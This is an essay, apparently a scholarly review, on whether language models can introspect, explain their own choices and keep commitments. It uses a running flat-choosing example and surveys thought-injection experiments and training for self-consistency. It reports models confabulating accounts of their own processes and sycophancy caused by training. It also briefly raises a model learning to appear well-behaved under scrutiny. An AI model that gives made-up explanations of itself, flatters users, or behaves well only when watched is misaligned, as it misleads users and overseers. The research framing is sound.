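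A language model can easily follow Byrne's procedure. If a user asks whether it believes that flat A is brighter, it can compare 0.9 with 0.4 and output "yes". If the user asks which flat it prefers, it can compare the flats again. The procedure helps much less when the user asks why the model chose flat A. If the model considers what is good about flat A, it will find the light, even if it picked flat A for being first in the list. To report truly that it chose flat A "because I cared more about light", the model therefore needs either a monitor or good evidence for an inference.

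Philosophers often add that introspection gives people privileged access, meaning information about themselves that an outside observer would lack. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger. You know whether you are hungry without watching yourself eat. Two groups of researchers disagree about how much privileged access a model needs before it counts as introspecting.

### Elephants and a thermometer

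Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, propose a lightweight definition under which a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. They don't require the model to have direct or privileged access to what it describes.

Comșa and Shanahan asked a version of Google's Gemini to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. It listed six steps and claimed to have read the poem aloud several times, which it had no means of doing. They think it was imitating the way human writers talk, so they don't count this as introspection. They also asked Gemini to write a sentence about elephants and then judge from the sentence whether its sampling temperature was high or low. At a low temperature, it wrote that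 elephants are the largest land animals and answered "LOW". At a high one, it wrote about relentless hordes stampeding across flood plains and answered "HIGH". They count this as a minimal example of introspection, because the temperature affected the sentence's style and the style led to the answer.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, reply with an example in which an experimenter takes a sleeping man's temperature, wakes him and shows him the thermometer. If he reads it and correctly says that he has a fever, his report counts as introspection under the lightweight definition, though it clearly isn't. They propose that a process is introspection only if it is more reliable than any process an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

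They also repeated the temperature experiment on four models from OpenAI and Google. When asked for a "crazy" sentence, the models nearly always reported a high temperature, and when asked for a factual one, a low temperature, whatever the real setting was. Models were no better at judging their own temperature than another model's, and neither kind of judgement was more accurate than guessing.

This is good evidence against trusting a model's reports of its temperature. It is weaker evidence against trusting reports of preferences, because software applies the temperature only after the network has computed its scores. There was nothing inside the network for a monitor to find, so the models could not have had an advantage over any other reader of the sentence.

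Song and colleagues' definition is useful for the flats example, where a stranger who sees the four scores and the letter "A" can work out with little effort that the model gave light more weight. By that definition, "I cared more about light" isn't introspection unless the model can do better than the stranger. It might do better by reporting that light had twice the weight of quiet, which one choice doesn't reveal, or that the order of the list determined its choice.

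### Injecting a thought

To test for access that no reader of the text could have, researchers can change a model's activations and leave the text alone. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic did this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. Lindsey sets four criteria for introspective awareness, which we can apply to "I cared more about light":

- Accuracy: the model did give light more weight.
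- Grounding: if it had weighted the two differently, it would have described the weighting differently.
- Internality: the influence doesn't pass through the model's own output, so reading the preference off the letter "A" doesn't count.
- Metacognitive representation: something in the network registers that the model has this preference, before or while it reports it. An urge to write the word "light" isn't enough.

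To get a vector for a concept, Lindsey recorded a model's activations as it read "Tell me about" followed by the word for that concept, then subtracted its average activations for other words. Lindsey then told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into its activations and asked whether it detected one. In some runs, Lindsey added a concept vector to the activations while the model read the question and wrote its answer. A run counted as a success only if the model said that it detected a thought, named the right concept, and claimed the detection before it had written the word. Without the last condition, the model could infer the concept from its own text, for example by noticing that it kept mentioning bread.

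Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 were the most successful models, and Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of runs at the best layer and strength. None of the production models claimed to detect a thought in 100 runs without an injection, which is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. Suppose that half of all runs contain an injection, and that the model reports one in 20% of these and never otherwise. Every "yes" is then correct, but 40 of every 90 runs in which the model says "no" also contain an injection, so a "no" is very weak evidence that there was none.

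Injections don't seem to give models a general bias towards saying "yes". When Lindsey tried them with unrelated questions whose answer was "no", the models didn't say "yes" more often. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) also concludes that such a bias is hard to reconcile with its results. It traces the ability to detect injections to the stage of post-training in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. This fits Lindsey's finding that models with only pretraining raised so many false alarms that they showed no net ability.

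The failures varied. In one, Lindsey injected "amphitheaters" at a late layer, and Opus 4.1 started to deny detecting anything, wrote the word in the middle of the denial, and then changed its answer. The successful answers often described how the thought felt, which Lindsey says the model may have made up. Lindsey also had no direct test for the fourth criterion.

A different experiment from the same work tested a report closer to "I chose A". The researchers wrote the word "bread" into the conversation as if it were Opus 4.1's own reply, where it made no sense. On the next turn, the model described the word as an accident. When they repeated this but injected the vector for bread into the activations before the false reply, the model described the word as intentional. Its answer therefore seems to have depended partly on its earlier activations, and not just on whether the word suited the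 conversation.

This test resembles choice blindness experiments, with the advantage that the researchers could change the model's earlier state as well as its reply. A similar test for the flats would replace the model's "A" with "B" and ask the model whether it meant that answer. Unlike "bread", "B" is a sensible answer, so the model might well accept it. Rejecting it would show that the model can tell its own choices from other people's, but not that it knows the reasons for its own.

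### What the models may be detecting

Singh and colleagues argue that researchers have claimed too much. They require both privileged access and what they call second-order computation, in which the network represents something about its own representations. A simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever the activations were unusually large. Its report would be accurate and would depend on the internal change, but nobody would call this self-monitoring.

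Some experiments don't even establish privileged access. Li Ji-An and colleagues recorded a model's activations for a set of sentences, sorted the sentences into two groups by those activations, and showed the model some labelled examples. The model could then label new sentences correctly, apparently by consulting its own internal states. But Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on only the vectors for the words, before the network's layers had processed them, and these classifiers matched or beat the model. When the groups came from a probe trained on shuffled labels, so that they no longer reflected what the sentences meant, the model did little better than always giving the more common label.

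They found the same in an experiment by Noam Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, in which models predicted which of two conflicting beliefs was stronger inside them. One belief might be that the capital of France is Paris, and the other, supplied by the prompt, that it is Rome. Classifiers given only two of the names, such as "France" and "Rome", did about as well as the models or better. In the flats example, a label for "the state that favours light is strong" would have the same flaw if the model could guess it from a mention of sunshine in the prompt.

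Injection avoids this problem because the text contains no clue to the answer. But an injection also makes the model's state unusual, and a model might detect only that. So Singh and colleagues added runs in which they injected nothing and instead told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had given the same pattern of results as Claude in the ordinary experiment, often classified these runs as injections. When the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a third answer, neither model could reliably distinguish the two kinds of interference.

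This confusion would be a serious fault for someone who wants to know why a model chose flat A. "The user talked me into it" and "I already preferred light" are different explanations, and a model that detects only that something is making it favour light can't identify which is true.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, also question whether models know what they have detected. They injected 821 concepts into two of the largest open models. At the best layer for each measure, Qwen3-235B claimed to detect an injection in 53.9% of its coherent answers, but named the right concept in only 13.9%. It raised no false alarms, though only 30 runs had no injection. When it named a specific wrong concept, it said "apple" almost three quarters of the time. The same model gives "apple" a probability of 97% when the prompt is "Name a word", so "apple"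 was probably a default answer.

They think the right answers don't come from recognising the concept either. An injection makes a model more likely to talk about the injected concept, so a model that is already looking for something to name will sometimes name that concept. As expected, correct names became much rarer when the injection stopped before the model began its answer. Putting the concept word into the conversation beforehand also raised correct naming more than detection, by up to 17.7 percentage points in Qwen, compared with 11.4 for detection.

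The detection rates may partly reflect suggestibility. At one of the more favourable settings, Qwen said in 29% of its coherent answers that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16.3% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It claimed to detect injected thoughts more often than it made either of these claims, so Lederman and Mahowald conclude that some of the detection is real.

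They compare their result to Nisbett and Wilson's view that people notice something has happened in their minds and then make up what it was. If they are right, injection experiments don't support an explanation like "because I cared more about light", which names a cause. Claude may be better than the open models at naming the injected concept. In Lindsey's experiments it had to name the right concept to succeed, but there too the injected vector could have helped by pushing it towards the word.

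### The parts that report a change

In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (September 2026), Zou, Sun and colleagues studied how the detection works. They gave models a prompt with ten labelled words, injected a concept at one of the words or at none, and asked for the label of the affected word or "none". They scored only the first token of the answer, so a model had no text of its own to use as evidence.

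| Model | Correct label after an injection | Correct "none" without one |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66% | 88% |

Guessing among the ten words would be right 10% of the time. These averages cover six ways of labelling the words, and the results varied widely between them. When the labels were digits in random order, Llama named a word in 87% of the runs without an injection. The researchers had also kept only the concepts that each model located best. Still, accuracy was below chance with random vectors of the same size as the concept vectors, so a rule based only on the size of the activations can't explain the results.

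They then looked for the attention heads responsible. An attention head is one of many units in a layer that carry information from earlier words to the current one. In each model, changing the output of 32 heads in the middle layers, which they call gate heads, could make the model name a word or answer "none". One or two heads in a later layer, the router heads, influenced which word it named. When the researchers replaced the gate heads' outputs with those from a run with an injection at one word, and the router heads' outputs with those from a run with an injection at a second word, the model usually named the second word. When they reset the gate heads' outputs to those from a run without an injection, the model mostly stopped naming words, even if the router heads still carried the injection's location.

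So a network can contain the information that a report needs and still output "none". Lederman and Mahowald found something similar in runs where their models denied any injection. The middle layers strongly favoured "yes", but later layers reversed this. A model's failure to report what influenced it therefore doesn't prove that nothing in the network registered the influence.

Zou and colleagues reply to Singh and colleagues that detecting an anomaly is not an alternative to introspection. They are willing to call a report introspective access if it depends on the internal change, doesn't go through the model's text, and isn't just the injected word appearing in the output. I doubt this dispute matters to the example of the flats. The model reported where a change was, and a person could likewise know that something had swayed her while she read the second advertisement, without knowing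 what it was.

It would matter more if the same heads helped models report states that nobody had injected. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) finds moderate overlap between the heads used to report injected changes and those used to report signals that arise naturally in the model, but leaves open whether models have privileged access without extra training. Zou and colleagues also cite work by Gurnee and colleagues (2026) on which representations a model can put into words. The preference experiments suggest that this needs studying, since models could describe preferences from the early layers much better than those from the late ones.

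### When the question changes the state

Developers and researchers often ask models to rate their own states with a number. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, tested these ratings in eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They trained probes for four states, such as how happy or interested a model was, and used them to track these states through ten-turn conversations. At every turn, they asked for a rating from 0 to 9 in a separate copy of the conversation.

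Asking the question shifted the probe's score by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, compared with the same point in a conversation that continued without it. A question about the length of the last reply, which mentions no inner state, shifted the score just as much. The ratings mostly followed the state after the question. Among the cases with a clear positive relationship, the probe explained 2.0% of the variation in ratings when the researchers read it before the question and 13.6% when they read it afterwards.

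The ratings depended on the probed states to some extent, since steering a state changed its rating in the expected direction in 25 of 32 cases. But a rating was more closely related to its own state than to any of the other three in only 9 of the 32. In one model, the happiness rating followed the interest probe far more closely than the happiness probe, so a self-report can depend on the network's states and still name the wrong one.

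This needn't undermine the ratings that models gave of how heavily they weighed ceiling height or floor area. Those preferences came from training, so they were in the parameters, which a question can't change. The question also can't change the activations that led to "A", because they belong to an earlier part of the conversation. But the model may answer from its state at the new position, which the question has just changed, and make little use of those earlier activations.

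### Whether there is anyone to introspect

All these experiments assume that a model could introspect. Zakharova, in *Missing the Subject*, argues that current models could not. Introspection takes time and needs a subject who lasts through it, and the philosopher Derek Parfit thought that a person lasts because of a chain of memories, beliefs and intentions with the right kind of cause. According to Zakharova, a chatbot has only a written record of the conversation, which the software feeds back in at every step. Such a record can be detailed even if there is no subject who could have looked inward, as with the diary of a character in a novel.

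I think this understates what carries over within one conversation. The experiment with "bread" suggests that Opus 4.1 used its earlier activations as well as the text. This continuity is limited and ends with the conversation. But explaining a choice made a moment ago doesn't seem to require much more, and people with severe amnesia can presumably still tell whether they are hungry.

Zakharova also argues that introspection can't be mistaken about whose state it reports. I can be wrong about whether what I feel is hunger, but, as the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker argued, I can't feel it and then wonder whether the hungry person is someone else. A model that infers its temperature from a sentence could make this mistake, because another model might have written the sentence. This is a strong objection to Comșa and Shanahan's example. It doesn't apply as easily to injected concepts, where the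 text is the same in every run and the model has no public evidence to use. However, Martorell and Bianchi found that ratings changed little when the question was about how the user seemed, as one would expect if the models weren't keeping track of whose state they were rating.

Finally, Zakharova objects that the lightweight account would count a heating system as introspecting if its thermostats monitored each room and sent the readings to the owner's phone. That seems right as a point about the word "introspection", but the readings are usually correct whether or not we call the system introspective.

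In *Introspective Machines*, Cappelen and Dever (2024) argue nearly the opposite, that human and machine introspection are deeply alike and that models may turn out to be better at it. They reject five objections, including that a model's knowledge is fixed while mental states change, and that post-training distorts what models say about themselves. The injection experiments help answer the first of these, because Opus 4.1 could not have learned from its training text which concept Lindsey was about to inject. The second is harder to dismiss. Some of Anthropic's older models were reluctant to take part, and versions with less training to refuse did better, so what a model says about its states depends partly on what its developers rewarded.

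They suggest that models could develop better theories of mind than people have, and so become more reliable introspectors. This makes sense on the inferential account, but even an excellent interpreter needs the right evidence, as the split-brain patient did. A model with an excellent theory of itself would also understand other models better, so the theory alone wouldn't give it privileged access to itself.

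### True without introspection

People accept many true statements about themselves that don't come from introspection. Someone who says "I'm allergic to penicillin" learned it from a doctor. The man in the earlier example who always chooses the brightest flat learned of this habit from his wife. If she is right, he is describing himself correctly, at a level that leaves out his neurons, and it would be strange to call his statement illegitimate because he didn't learn it by looking inward.

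Likewise, a model's statement "I usually put light before quiet" is a true higher-level account if the model's choices depend on such a weighting. This holds whether the model learned the sentence in training, inferred it from a record of its choices, or used some internal monitor. Introspection is relevant to how the model came to make the statement, and to how far we should trust it when we can't check.

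A model could even find out by experiment. Comșa and Shanahan imagine models that run code to learn about themselves, for example by generating several answers to the same question and measuring how far they agree. A model with such tools could rerun the prompt with the flats in the opposite order and, if it still picked flat A, report that the order made no difference. An outsider could run the same test, so by Song and colleagues' definition this isn't introspection. The test would still be better evidence than most of the introspective reports described so far.

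### Exceptions and new cases

A report that doesn't depend on the real cause will fail when the cause changes. Suppose light decides 90 of a model's 100 choices and the order of the list decides the other 10. One version of the model has learned to say "light" every time, so it is right 90% of the time. Another has imperfect access to the cause and names it correctly 80% of the time, whichever it is. If the user then moves to prompts where light decides fewer of the choices, the first version will be right less often, while the second will still be right 80% of the time.

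| Choices out of 100 that light decides | Correct explanations if the model always says "light" | Correct explanations with 80% access |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 90 | 80 |
| 50 | 50 | 80 |
| 10 | 10 | 80 |

On familiar prompts, the version without access is more accurate, but it gets every exception wrong, so it can't help find them. The version with access answers "the order" in 26 of the first 100 cases and is right in only 8 of them. Still, when it gives that answer, the chance that the order determined the choice is 31% rather than 10%, which could be enough reason to swap the flats and check.

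The comparison assumes that access works equally well everywhere, which isn't guaranteed. Opus 4.1 detected abstract concepts such as justice and betrayal more often than other kinds, and the results for Zou and colleagues' models varied widely depending on the labels. But any access gives a report some chance of changing when the cause changes, whereas a model without access needs new evidence or further training to update its report.

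### Authority over an outside observer

We normally trust people's explanations of their own actions over other people's, unless we have a reason not to. One justification is that they have better evidence. For example, people choosing homes reported how much each feature mattered to them more accurately than observers who had seen every choice they made. If a model has no inner access, this justification doesn't apply to it. Its explanation is then an interpretation of the text, and a user with the same text could produce another that deserves just as much trust.

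A model with access to its own workings would have an advantage over a user, who sees only the prompt and the reply, but not over a researcher who has the parameters. The researcher can read any activation, patch it, and run the model again as often as necessary, which no psychologist can do with a person. When Claude misdescribed how it had added 36 and 59, any access it had to its own workings gave it no advantage over the researchers.

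Song and colleagues' condition considers how much work an explanation takes, which matters here because tracing one addition takes experts a great deal of work, while a user can ask "why?" in a second. If a model could report the cause of its choice as easily as it writes any other sentence, it would be worth asking, even if researchers with enough time could always do better. But if those researchers found that swapping the flats had changed the answer, the model's statement that it cared about light would be no reason to doubt them.

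## Stating a choice as making a commitment

A tenant who tells a letting agent "I'll take the quiet flat" is usually making a commitment, not describing herself. The agent will stop showing the flat to other people and expect her to sign. If she doesn't, he will complain that she let him down, not that she made a bad prediction. Philosophers call a first-person statement of belief or intention an avowal if it commits the speaker instead of reporting on her as an observer would. Language models often produce similar sentences, such as "I'll put quiet first." If some of these are avowals, a user could rely on them even if the model has no access to its own workings, because keeping a commitment depends on what the model does next.

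### Correcting the word or the deed

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe began *Intention* (1957) with the difference between predicting what one will do and expressing an intention to do it. "I'm going to be sick" is normally a prediction, which the speaker supports with evidence, while "I'm going for a walk" normally expresses an intention, which the speaker supports with a reason for walking. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a statement about one's own future expresses an intention if it makes sense to ask the speaker "Why?" as a request for a reason for acting.

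Anscombe held that people know what they are intentionally doing without observing it. A man sawing a plank doesn't have to watch his arm to know that he is sawing. He may not know that he is sawing his neighbour's plank, because one action has many descriptions and he knows it under only some of them. Similarly, ignorance of its activations wouldn't prevent a model from stating that it is going to recommend the quiet flat.

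Anscombe compares this kind of knowledge to a shopping list. Suppose a man goes shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If butter is on both the list and the detective's record but the basket contains margarine, the man has to change what is in the basket, while the detective has to change his record.

We can tell an avowal from a report by what we correct when the statement and the speaker's behaviour differ. We correct the behaviour if the statement was an avowal and the statement if it was a report. A model that says "I'll book a viewing of the quiet flat" and then books one at the bright flat should change the booking. If it says "I usually put light before quiet" and a hundred of its choices show the opposite, it should correct its description.

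Sometimes a stated choice and the later action differ, and neither needs correcting. A tenant who intends to take a quiet flat can change her mind when she learns that it is damp, and it will still be true that she intended to take it. *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31* quotes Anscombe's remark that an intention can be complete even if the person never carries it out.

### Making up one's mind and living up to it

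Richard Moran extended this approach to beliefs and other attitudes. He thinks we can't understand self-knowledge if we treat people only as observers of their own minds, because they also help determine what they think. In Byrne's account of introspection, a woman finds out whether she believes flat A is brighter by considering the flat, whereas in Moran's she makes up her mind by considering it. Moran contrasts this with a patient whose therapist convinces her that she resents her brother. The patient can report the resentment, and may be right, but she can't avow it if she sees nothing to resent him for.

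McGeer (2007), in *The moral development of first-person authority*, also thinks that people have authority over their attitudes because they shape them, but puts more weight on self-regulation. A man who says that he wants to spend less on rent now has a reason to turn down an expensive flat, and his friends have a reason to object if he takes it. By acting on what he said, he makes it true. McGeer says that such a speaker has "maker's knowledge", in contrast to the knowledge of an accurate observer. A cook has this kind of knowledge that there is salt in the soup, because she is putting it in. McGeer also connects this authority with the practice of holding one another to account.

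*Expressing First-Person Authority* argues that we defer to people about their own attitudes, such as their intentions, partly because those attitudes are up to them. This explanation doesn't apply to everything people say about themselves, since nobody can make "I'm allergic to penicillin" true by resolving to live up to it. *First-Personal Self-Knowledge* similarly argues that self-ascriptions constitute what they describe in only a few kinds of case, including intentions such as "I intend to spend more quality time with my kids."

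Blackwood objects to accounts based on self-regulation and argues, following Wittgenstein, that a sincere self-ascription simply expresses the state it mentions. The disagreement matters when a model's words depend on a random draw. Suppose the model gives "quiet" and "bright" equal probability as the next word after "I'll take the", and the software draws "quiet". The sentence then has no earlier intention to express. On McGeer's account that needn't be a problem, because the model can still live up to the sentence, just as a woman who tosses a coin to choose between two flats can then sign for the chosen one. Later behaviour can't do the same for "I was thinking of a pencil", in the guessing game described earlier, because that sentence is about the past.

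### What a model would need

For "I'll put quiet first" to work as a commitment, at least three things have to be true of the model:

- The statement influences what it does later. If it would have done the same without the statement, it has only made a good prediction.
- The influence lasts as long as the statement claims. "For this search" is a smaller commitment than "always".
- The model responds to criticism. If a user points out a breach, it should correct its behaviour or give a reason for changing its plan.

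Keshet, who argues that models cannot commit themselves at all, would also require that the statement mean something to the model, which is harder to test than the three conditions above.

Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, gives a behavioural account of when an AI system holds a commitment. A commitment takes more than a tendency to act in some way. According to the philosopher Akeel Bilgrami, committed people must also be prepared to criticise themselves or accept criticism when they fall short, and to try to do better. Fleig-Goldstein doubts that researchers will soon be able to identify such attitudes inside a network, and proposes looking for a "meta-reflective capacity" instead. A system has this capacity for a goal if it keeps pursuing the goal as well as it can when someone changes its constraints, switching methods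 if the old one is no longer the best.

For example, researchers could remove the scores for quiet from the descriptions of the flats. A model committed to finding a quiet flat should then look for other clues, such as a bus stop under the window, or ask the user, whereas a model that only compares two numbers would have nothing to compare.

Fleig-Goldstein measures the strength of a commitment by what makes it fail. Let F₁ and F₂ be the sets of constraints under which two systems stop doing their best at the same goal. The first system is more strongly committed if F₁ is a proper subset of F₂, meaning that every constraint that stops the first also stops the second, but some constraints stop only the second. A vegan who eats meat only when starving is more committed than one who also eats it to avoid offending a host. If one vegan eats meat only when starving and another only to avoid offending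 a host, the account doesn't rank them.

Some apparent breaches of a commitment are exceptions to it. Two vegetarians may both eat meat when starving, one because her willpower fails and the other because she thinks the rule has an exception for survival. More willpower would change only what the first one does. Similarly, a model that promises to put quiet first and then recommends a noisy flat because the quiet one is damp may have broken its promise or applied an exception it never stated. Researchers could vary the damp and the noise separately to find out which.

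Fleig-Goldstein concludes that language models have real but limited commitments. When a user told GPT-3 that 3 + 3 is 7, it often agreed, but GPT-4 stuck to 6. This is weak evidence of a commitment to the truth, because a fixed tendency to repeat familiar sums would give the same result. Some image generators' failures seem more informative. When asked for a picture of a room with no elephant, they drew one with an elephant. When users complained, the systems apologised, which normally implies that the speaker will try to do better, but they then drew another elephant.

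A model could have a commitment in Fleig-Goldstein's sense without stating it, or state one it doesn't have. To find out whether stating a commitment matters, we have to look at what happens afterwards.

### A promise within one conversation

Suppose a user mentions that she works nights, and the model replies, "From now on I'll put quiet first." Every later forward pass in the conversation can use this sentence as input. Ten messages later, she asks about flat C, which scores 0.9 for light and 0.3 for quiet, and flat D, which scores 0.5 and 0.7. With weights of 80 for light and 40 for quiet, C gets 84 and D gets 68. With the weights reversed, C gets 60 and D gets 76, so the model should recommend D to keep its promise.

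If the model recommends C, the user can object that it promised to put quiet first. It might then switch to D and recommend quiet flats from then on, which treats the promise as a commitment. It might reply that it evidently cares more about light, which treats the promise as a mistaken report. Or it might apologise and recommend another noisy flat, like the systems that kept drawing elephants.

A model that gives in to every complaint would also switch to D, so researchers should try a false complaint too, such as "You said you'd put light first." A model that is keeping a commitment should point out what it actually wrote.

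Even if the model always kept its promise, that wouldn't show that the promise had any influence, because the night shifts are already a reason to recommend quiet flats. Suppose the model recommends the quieter flat in 85 of 100 later pairs. Researchers could delete only the promise from the conversation and run the model again on the same pairs. If the number barely changes, say to 84, the promise made almost no difference, but if it falls to 50, the promise mattered a great deal.

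They could also replace the model's sentence with an instruction from the user, "From now on, put quiet first." If the effect is the same, the model may be treating its own promise as one more instruction. That would be enough for someone who just wants a quiet flat, but Moran and McGeer mean more than that by commitment.

Promises are harder to keep in long conversations, because models often make poor use of information in the middle of a long text, a problem Fleig-Goldstein also mentions. If the software shortens the conversation to save space, it may remove the promise.

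### The same promise the next day

The next day the user opens a new conversation. Without stored memory, the promise is not in the input, and making it did not change the model's parameters. So the model promised more than it could deliver when it said "from now on". It may still recommend quiet flats, perhaps because training gave it a general preference for them, but then it would have done so without the promise.

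The user could remind the model, "Yesterday you promised to put quiet first." The model may well comply, but it would probably also comply if she had invented the promise. A person who has forgotten a promise can at least sometimes remember it when reminded.

Developers can give a chatbot memory by saving notes and inserting them into later conversations. A note such as "Promised to put quiet first for this user" can influence the next day's recommendations. Whether the model is then keeping its own promise depends on what "I" refers to, but it can honour the promise either way, just as an employee who takes over a colleague's clients can honour the colleague's promises. Without such a note, the model should say "I'll put quiet first in this conversation."

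### Training words and behaviour to agree

Developers could also train a model so that its statements and behaviour match. Ordinary training mostly scores each output separately, so it can reward "I put quiet first" in one conversation and a noisy recommendation in another. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose scoring related outputs together. Let x₁ to xₙ be a set of prompts, and y₁ to yₙ the model's outputs. A function φ gives 0 if the outputs are consistent and −1 if they aren't. One version of the proposal is to choose the parameters θ that maximise

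L(θ) + λ · E[φ(x₁, …, xₙ, y₁, …, yₙ)]

Here L is the ordinary training objective, E is the average over the model's possible outputs, and λ sets how much consistency counts.

Suppose a model says that it always picks the quieter flat, but does so in only 70 of 100 cases. If we score each choice against the statement, the average of φ is −0.3. Training could raise this average by changing the statement or by changing the other 30 choices. Pres and colleagues call the first self-description, which corresponds to correcting the detective's record, and the second self-alignment, which corresponds to correcting the shopper's basket. φ alone therefore doesn't determine whether the model learns to describe its choices accurately or to act as it said it does.

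They work through eight case studies but report no new experiments. Most of the cases restate existing problems and methods in terms of φ, and two propose new uses, such as training a model to write prompts that would make it break a given rule. In calibration, one of the self-description cases, a model states how likely it is to answer a question correctly, and training compares this estimate with how often it succeeds over repeated attempts. In the self-alignment case, a model grades its own summaries and is then trained to write summaries that it grades highly. The experiments by Plunkett and colleagues and by Li and colleagues, which trained models to describe preferences and internal computations, are examples of self-description.

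Self-alignment is closer to what McGeer describes. Pres and colleagues note that models often claim good traits on questionnaires but don't show them in their behaviour, and suggest training models to match those claims. Here the developer corrects the model's behaviour, whereas a person who lives up to what she said corrects her own. Training could still produce a model that keeps its promises, if the model learns to act on whatever it has said and not just on the particular claims in the training data.

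A model can also easily be consistent in ways that are useless. One that says "I consider every flat on its merits" will rarely contradict itself, because almost any choice fits that description. Pres and colleagues therefore want to combine consistency with training that rewards helpful and specific answers. They also cite a study by Africa and Mani (2026) in which consistency training sometimes made models more sycophantic (more inclined to tell users what they want to hear). They warn that a consistent model could still be unsafe, for example if it has learned to appear well-behaved under scrutiny.

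### A common cause

If a model says that it prioritises quiet and then does so, one did not necessarily cause the other. Training could have produced both, just as hot weather increases sales of both ice cream and sunscreen.

Developers openly try to shape both how a model behaves and how it describes itself. In 2022 Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic described a method in which a model criticises and revises its own responses according to written principles, and then learns from the results. The principles that Anthropic published for Claude in 2023 favoured responses that were honest and harmless, and responses that were less likely to imply that the assistant had preferences or feelings.

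Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026), in *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, measured how post-training changes self-description. They developed a questionnaire with two scales, each scored from 0 to 1. One covers pleasant experiences such as warmth and absorption, with items like "even little things can make me happy". The other covers distress, loss of control and personal flaws. They compared 67 models before and after post-training:

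- Scores for pleasant experiences rose in 62 of the 67 models, by 0.20 on average across all of them, and the average rose for every one of the 11 developers.
- Scores for distress and flaws rose by only 0.04 on average, with large changes in both directions. In one Qwen model they fell from 0.47 to 0.08.

In the wider sample, larger post-trained models tended to score lower for distress and flaws (a correlation of −0.42), while base models showed almost no relationship between size and score (0.11). The researchers hadn't planned to test this and say it needs to be confirmed on new models.

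In an earlier group of 41 models, the quarter with the lowest scores on this scale averaged 0.19 on the distress items when answering as themselves, but 0.47 when answering as a typical person. So they could readily produce these answers but mostly did not give them about themselves. In one family of models, whose developers released copies from each stage of post-training, the large changes on this scale came from fine-tuning on sample responses. A model's descriptions of its inner life therefore depend heavily on the examples its developers chose.

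Base models can't use the chat format, so the researchers had to question them differently for this comparison, and some of the change could come from the format. The claim is that training is a common cause of what models say and what they do, but the study measured only self-description, so it supports only the first part. Plisiecki and colleagues cite work by Contreras (2026) in which models' self-reports largely failed to predict their behaviour, as we might expect if developers train the two with different examples.

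When a model's behaviour matches its general description of itself, this is therefore weak evidence that it acts that way because of what it said. A better test is to delete the promise from the conversation and see whether the behaviour changes, because this removes the statement but leaves the trained parameters the same.

### Whether saying it makes it true

If people can make some self-ascriptions true, it might seem that developers can make anything true of a model by training it to say so. A company could train a chatbot to output "I care about fairness" and announce that the chatbot had avowed it.

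But an avowal sets a standard that the speaker can fail to meet, so making it doesn't make it true. In the example of the night shifts, the model broke its promise by recommending the noisier flat in 15 of 100 pairs. Without the promise, it would have done so in 50, so the promise prevented about 35 such recommendations. If the model had recommended the noisier flat in 50 pairs either way, its promise would have been empty, however often training had rewarded such sentences.

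Some philosophers think people need this kind of evidence about themselves too. Eric Schwitzgebel says he values his family above his work, but he leaves for work early, comes home late and thinks about philosophy on family holidays. He takes this to show how poorly we know our own values, though he may just be failing to live up to them. *Knowing oneself in action* (2024) argues that making a decision isn't always enough for someone to know what she is committed to, and that she also needs evidence of how well her actions fit the decision. Researchers can rerun a model's conversation without the model's statement of its choice, which they can't do with Schwitzgebel's life and his statement about his family.

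The objection is still a good one against claims too vague to break. A user learns very little from "I care about fairness" unless it rules something out, such as recommending a worse flat because the landlord pays commission. The reply also doesn't show that a model that keeps its promises is committed in Keshet's sense. Having learned the behaviour in training doesn't settle this either way. Fleig-Goldstein thinks a dog that has learned to leave food on the table has a limited commitment, which is stronger if the dog resists more temptation, but doesn't think we should hold the dog morally responsible when it gives in.

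### Why this doesn't help with past choices

"I chose flat A because I cared more about light" explains a past choice. If the model picked flat A because it came first in the list, nothing the model does later can make that explanation true, so it can only correct what it said.

Later behaviour can still make the explanation look true. The explanation stays in the conversation, and the model may start to favour bright flats because of it. A user who checks the explanation against the next five recommendations would then find that it fits all of them. Researchers should check it against choices the model made before giving the explanation, or run the later choices in a copy of the conversation with the explanation deleted.

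The model could say "I recommend flat A because it has more light" instead. The user can then hold it to that reason. If she points out that the listing was wrong and flat B is brighter, the model should change its recommendation or explain why not. But the model's statement doesn't show that light led it to output "A".

Anscombe thought that people know some causes without observation, as when someone says what made him jump. But saying that something made him jump doesn't make it the cause. If he blames the doorbell when the cat made him jump, he is wrong, even if he jumps the next time the doorbell rings.
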